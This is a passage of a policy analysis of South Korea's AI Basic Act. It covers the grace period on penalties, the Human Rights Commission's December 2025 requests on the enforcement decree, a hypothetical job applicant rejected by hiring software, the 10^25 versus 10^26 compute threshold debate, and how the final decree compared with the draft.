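Hwang's bill did not pass before the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Articles 31 to 35 came into force with the rest of it. Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirement in partial amendment to Basic Act*, a tracker entry, lists the bill as "under deliberation" and records no step after its introduction.

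Lawmakers have since proposed changing the duties. An (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that they introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from labelling, and another would classify software that assigns work and manages staff as high-impact AI. None of the bills An describes would suspend the duties. Busan Ilbo reported that in October the business federation 한국경제인협회 asked for 19 changes to the law and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as services for customers.

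Companies got a grace period on penalties. The Ministry of Science and ICT presented its draft decree on 8 September 2025, a week after the Commission's announcement, and promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a guidance period before fines, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports. A week is too short for the opinion to have had much influence on the draft. In November, the ministry said the period would last at least a year and promised a help desk, expert advice, and money towards verification, certification and impact assessments. The grace period now covers investigations as well as fines.

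The duties remain in force, and Lee Keun-woo notes that the government has deferred only the sanctions. A company that fails to label a realistic synthetic video in 2026 is breaking Article 31, even though MSIT will not fine it for now. Lee advises companies to record why they decided that a system was not high-impact, since they may later have to prove that they checked.

For a company willing to take the risk, the first year may still feel much like a suspension. Fines under Article 34 depend on corrective orders, and MSIT is unlikely to issue many while it is holding back on investigations. But a careful company has to comply now, and MSIT can end the grace period without a vote in the Assembly. The promised minimum runs until 22 January 2027. At the end of August 2026, Lee still said the grace period would last at least one year and mentioned no extension, though under that wording MSIT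 can continue it past January without announcing one.

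## The December 2025 opinion on the Enforcement Decree

The AI Basic Act leaves many details to a presidential decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) missed its own June 2025 deadline for a draft and released a first version on 8 September, according to Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry published a revised draft on 12 November and took comments until 22 December. In an opinion dated 21 December, the Commission asked for changes to most of the draft's provisions on protection.

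On 29 December, fifteen civil society groups, including trade unions, consumer organisations and digital rights campaigners, set out the opinion's eight requests in Korea CSO's *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*. The groups wanted the same changes, so their summary may be more forceful than the original. They date the draft 16 November, but the ministry's press release is dated 12 November, which is more likely to be right.

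### What the draft left open

The Act lists ten high-impact areas and lets the government add more by decree, but the draft decree added none. It gave factors for judging individual systems, such as the severity and frequency of the risk to basic rights, and MSIT said it would set more detailed criteria with the ministry responsible for each sector. A company selling software that reads pupils' emotions could not have told from the draft whether the high-impact duties applied to it.

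The draft was more specific where it limited the Act. It let the heads of the National Intelligence Service, the defence ministry and the national police designate AI as serving only defence or national security, which exempts it from the whole Act. It listed cases in which officials could decline to investigate a complaint. It also treated a business that built its service on a developer's system as having met the main duties for high-impact AI if the developer had met them.

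### The Commission's requests

The Commission wanted the decree to name high-impact areas and to include among them, at a minimum, practices that other countries ban as an affront to human dignity, such as emotion recognition at work and in schools. A decree cannot prohibit what the statute allows, so this was about the most the Commission could ask for at this stage. Even then, a practice that the EU forbids would have been lawful in South Korea as long as the seller had a risk plan and kept the required records.

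The Commission's second request was for operators' duties to cover affected persons, such as job applicants, patients and people seeking loans. The draft's rules on duties for high-impact AI dealt only with users.

The Commission wanted a narrower exclusion for defence and security, with the presidential AI committee reviewing each designation. MSIT's comparison with the EU AI Act is weakest on policing, because the EU Act excludes national security but applies to ordinary police work. Under the Korean draft, the police chief could have designated a face-matching system as national security AI without needing the agreement of anyone outside the security agencies.

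The Commission also asked MSIT to:

- lower the computing threshold for safety duties from 10^26 to 10^25 operations;
- make operators keep documents for ten years, not five, and turn a duty to "make efforts" to cooperate into a duty to cooperate;
- have impact assessments check a system's intended purpose, repeat them before any significant change in function, and let public bodies request the documents;
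- delete the exceptions to investigations;
- put human rights experts on the presidential committee, and involve them in impact assessments and in writing the guidelines.

The Commission objected to the investigation exceptions because the Act gives the minister a power to investigate and does not authorise a decree to narrow it. This is a good argument, but MSIT could use the same argument against the Commission's request on affected persons, because Article 34 of the Act requires plans to protect "users" and mentions nobody else. The request has a stronger legal basis for explanations. Article 34 also requires a plan for explaining a system's results, without specifying who should receive the explanation, and Article 3 already states that affected persons should be able to get one. A decree could therefore have required the plan to include explanations for affected persons without going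 beyond the Act.

### An applicant rejected by hiring software

Suppose a developer sells software that scores CVs and recorded interviews. An employer uses it to rank 300 applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 files. An applicant aged 54 ranks 212th and is rejected.

The software is probably high-impact. Lee Keun-woo contrasts a tool that corrects spelling in CVs with one that ranks applicants and so in practice decides who drops out. The developer must therefore carry out the Article 34 duties. Under the draft it also had to publish the main points of its risk and explanation plans, its measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person supervising the system, though it could leave out trade secrets. It had to keep its documents for five years and try to carry out an impact assessment.

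The employer's duties are less certain. According to Park, the ministry's position is that the employer is only a user and has no duties under the Act. Chang says the law's biggest problem is this exemption for companies and hospitals that use AI. Lee Keun-woo, however, writes as if such companies were covered, and gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens applicants with AI. The ministry's own guidance for operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, is also unclear. The ministry answers a model question from a business that bought a system and only runs it by saying that a business using a developer's AI also needs a risk plan, though it may adopt the developer's. This could apply to the employer, or only to a company that resells the software as a service.

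If the employer counts as an operator, it may ask the developer for the material it needs to meet its duties, but the developer only has to make an effort to provide it. Lee Keun-woo advises companies to secure the right to these documents in the purchase contract. This is sensible for a large employer, but not much use to a small one that has to accept the seller's standard terms.

The applicant can demand very little. Article 3 sets out the principle that she should get an explanation, but she has no procedure for obtaining one. The ministry's guidance calls for a way to object to a result, such as review by a human expert, but for users rather than applicants. She could use the Personal Information Protection Act if the employer's process was fully automated, but the employer would probably reply that a recruiter made the choice.

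The applicant could also complain to MSIT, but the draft let officials decline to investigate complaints made for an improper purpose. BSA's comments on the draft decree (2025) quote the first example of such a purpose, which is the complainant's private interest. An applicant who complains because she wanted the job has a private interest. MSIT probably had competitors and serial complainants in mind, but on a literal reading an official could have turned her away.

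Under the Commission's changes, the duties would cover affected persons, so the developer's explanation plan would have to include something for people like the applicant. A binding duty to cooperate would allow an employer that wanted to answer her to get the reasons from the developer. Without the investigation exceptions, her complaint could not fail merely because she had something to gain.

The longer retention period matters if she learns of the problem late. Discrimination by software usually shows up as a pattern across many applicants, and collecting the cases may take years. The Korean Civil Act allows a claim for damages up to ten years after the wrongful act, provided the victim sues within three years of learning about it. If she learned in 2033 that a rejection in 2026 was discriminatory, she might still have a claim, but the developer could already have destroyed the documents.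 The EU Act also requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to be kept for ten years.

Impact assessment would have changed too. The Commission wanted a new assessment before a change such as adding interview scoring a year after launch, and that assessment might have shown that the software marked down older people's speech or expressions. MSIT had considered people like her, since its examples for the draft's assessment rules include job seekers as an affected group and sex discrimination in hiring as a possible harm. But the Act does not oblige anyone to do an impact assessment, and the Commission's requests would not have changed that, because the weak wording is in Article 35 of the Act itself.

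### The tenfold gap in the compute threshold

The threshold counts the arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. It is a total, although the English translation of MSIT's press release wrongly adds "per second". A common approximation for large language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable values and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. To reach 10^26 it would need about 170 trillion. A developer could also get there with 300 billion parameters and 56 trillion tokens, but either way the training run takes ten times as much computation.

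The Commission's figure matches the one in the EU Act, while MSIT's matches the one in California's law on frontier AI. MSIT justified its choice by citing international trends and technical progress. The civil society groups objected that no system in South Korea reached the ministry's figure.

CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, opposed any threshold of this kind. It argued that a fixed number soon goes out of date because more efficient models need less computation to reach advanced capabilities. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable to those the rule would cover, but that was trained too efficiently to reach the threshold. Even a threshold ten times lower would not have covered DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion parameters active for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to roughly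 3 × 10^24 operations.

A lower threshold still looks like the better choice, because computation was never meant to be the only test. According to BSA, MSIT's draft notice on safety added two conditions: the system must use the most advanced AI technology of its time, and it must risk widespread and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. If the threshold were 10^25, more models would be examined, and these conditions could exclude the harmless ones. A 10^26 threshold would miss dangerous models efficient enough to need less computation than that. CCIA conceded that the safety duties were not strict and matched what companies already did voluntarily, so including a few models unnecessarily should add little burden.

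### What BSA and CCIA wanted instead

BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, which sells personnel software. In comments filed on 22 December, the day after the Commission's opinion, it asked the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36. It argued that a grace period on fines was not enough, because companies would still be breaking the law and officials could still investigate them. BSA also complained that companies would have less than a month between the end of the consultation and the start of the Act. This complaint was fair, since 98 per cent of the 101 Korean AI start-ups in a December 2025 survey cited by Lee did not feel ready to comply.

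In October, CCIA had commented on the September draft, asking MSIT to delay enforcement by at least six months and preferably a year. It also argued that the rule requiring companies to publish their risk management measures went beyond the Act. The Commission later made a similar argument about the investigation exceptions. Each was probably right that the rule it objected to stretched MSIT's powers.

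The Commission and BSA disagreed most sharply over investigations. The Commission wanted fewer limits on them, while BSA wanted to add requirements that officials have reasonable grounds to believe a violation had occurred before any investigation and get a court's permission before entering a company's premises. Court approval for a search is a normal safeguard. The demand for reasonable grounds is harder to accept in a case like the rejected applicant's, because the evidence that the software ranks older people lower is in the developer's files, and she has only her own rejection to show.

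Industry's view of who should carry the duties was closer to that of the law's critics than one might expect. CCIA wanted whoever decides how and where an AI system operates to bear the main responsibility for notices, risk management and impact assessments. BSA wanted MSIT to delete the rule that let a business rely on the developer's compliance, because developers cannot supervise a system in settings they never see. Software sellers have an obvious interest in passing duties on to their customers, but in the hiring case their reasoning supports placing the duties on the employer, which is where Park and Chang think they belong.

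MSIT held a briefing on 24 December, two days after comments closed. The civil society groups inferred that the briefing was mainly for industry, though they acknowledged that the discussion was not public. Ministries are not obliged to answer an opinion, and it is unclear whether MSIT replied to this one.

### The decree in force

The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). MSIT's guidance for operators quotes the article on high-impact duties as Article 27. That article was Article 26 in the draft, so the guidance appears to quote the final text.

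| The Commission's request | November 2025 draft | Final decree |
|---|---|---|
| Name high-impact areas, including emotion recognition at work and school | No areas added | Apparently none added; Lee Keun-woo still counted ten in August 2026 |
| Extend operators' duties to affected persons | Users only | Users only (Article 27) |
| Narrow the defence and security exclusion, with committee review | Intelligence, defence and police chiefs designate systems | Unclear |
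| Lower the threshold to 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Keep documents for ten years | Five years | Five years |
| Make cooperation a binding duty | Developers make an effort | Developers make an effort |
| Strengthen impact assessments | Seven items to cover | Unclear |
| Delete exceptions to investigations | Two kinds of exception | Unclear |
| Include human rights experts | Apparently no such rule | Unclear |

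The Commission did not get what it asked for on any of the requests with a known outcome. It may have done better on some of the other four, but the parts of the decree that are easiest to compare give little reason to expect that.

The final Article 27 improves on the draft in one way that is not on the Commission's list, as the groups give it. The draft treated a business relying on a compliant developer as having met all of its Article 34 duties. The final text does this only for the first three duties: the risk plan, the explanation plan and the protection of users. The business must still arrange human oversight and keep its own documents. This partly addresses BSA's objection, though BSA wanted the whole rule deleted. If the employer in the hiring example counts as an operator, it must now put someone in charge of the software.

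Another change, by contrast, weakened the disclosure requirement. In its summary of the draft, the ministry said operators would post their measures on a website. Article 27 lets them post the information at an office or place of business instead, where a rejected applicant is unlikely to see it.

### Practice in 2026

MSIT published draft guidance on impact assessment in September 2025, as one of five sets of guidelines. It is unclear which body wrote it. The guidance for operators credits the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that works for the ministry, with a different set, on deciding what counts as high-impact. Chang told Heinrich Böll Stiftung in June 2026 that MSIT had not consulted the Commission on impact assessment, though MSIT's account may differ. Even if she is right, the ministry knew the Commission's views, because the Commission had offered it an assessment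 tool in 2024 and asked for stronger assessments in December 2025.

The NIA has few people for this work. At a parliamentary audit on 15 October 2026, the lawmaker Kim Sun-min presented figures showing that all eight staff assigned to high-impact AI also had other duties (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026, *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*). The agency's business plan put the high-impact work at about 30 per cent. If that means 30 per cent of each person's time, the eight amount to about 2.4 full-time posts for a system that covers hiring, lending, medicine and schools. The agency's head acknowledged the staff shortage and said he would consider adding people.

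The government revised the decree in July 2026 to match the amendments the Assembly had passed the previous December. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists the subjects as public procurement of AI, support for people who have difficulty using it, funding for start-ups, and research institutes. The Commission had requested none of these. The version that MSIT put out for comment in May, which Shin & Kim summarise, does mention job seekers, but as people who may be unable to afford good AI services. The Act requires the government to let such groups take part in making policy, so job seekers may be included in that process, but they gain no right against an employer whose software rejects them.

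Some pending bills would cover more. According to An, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers proposed the bill on AI that assigns work and manages staff, which also covers job placement. The law's present list mentions hiring, so it is clearer about job applicants than about employees. Kim Sung-won, whose 2024 bill had revived "allow first, regulate later", introduced a bill on 3 August 2026 that would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could include efficient models that fall below a computing threshold.

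Rights to refuse AI and to demand an explanation may come from a different regulator. The Korea Media Communications Commission is preparing a separate law to protect users of AI services delivered over communications networks, as Park Jun-ho (2026) reports in *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진*. Ryu Shin-hwan, one of its commissioners, announced the plan in September 2026. It is unclear whether the law would also give people a right to have decisions reviewed, or whether "users" would include an applicant scored by software that somebody else chose. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the continued lack of procedures for deciding liability and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident, according to Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026).
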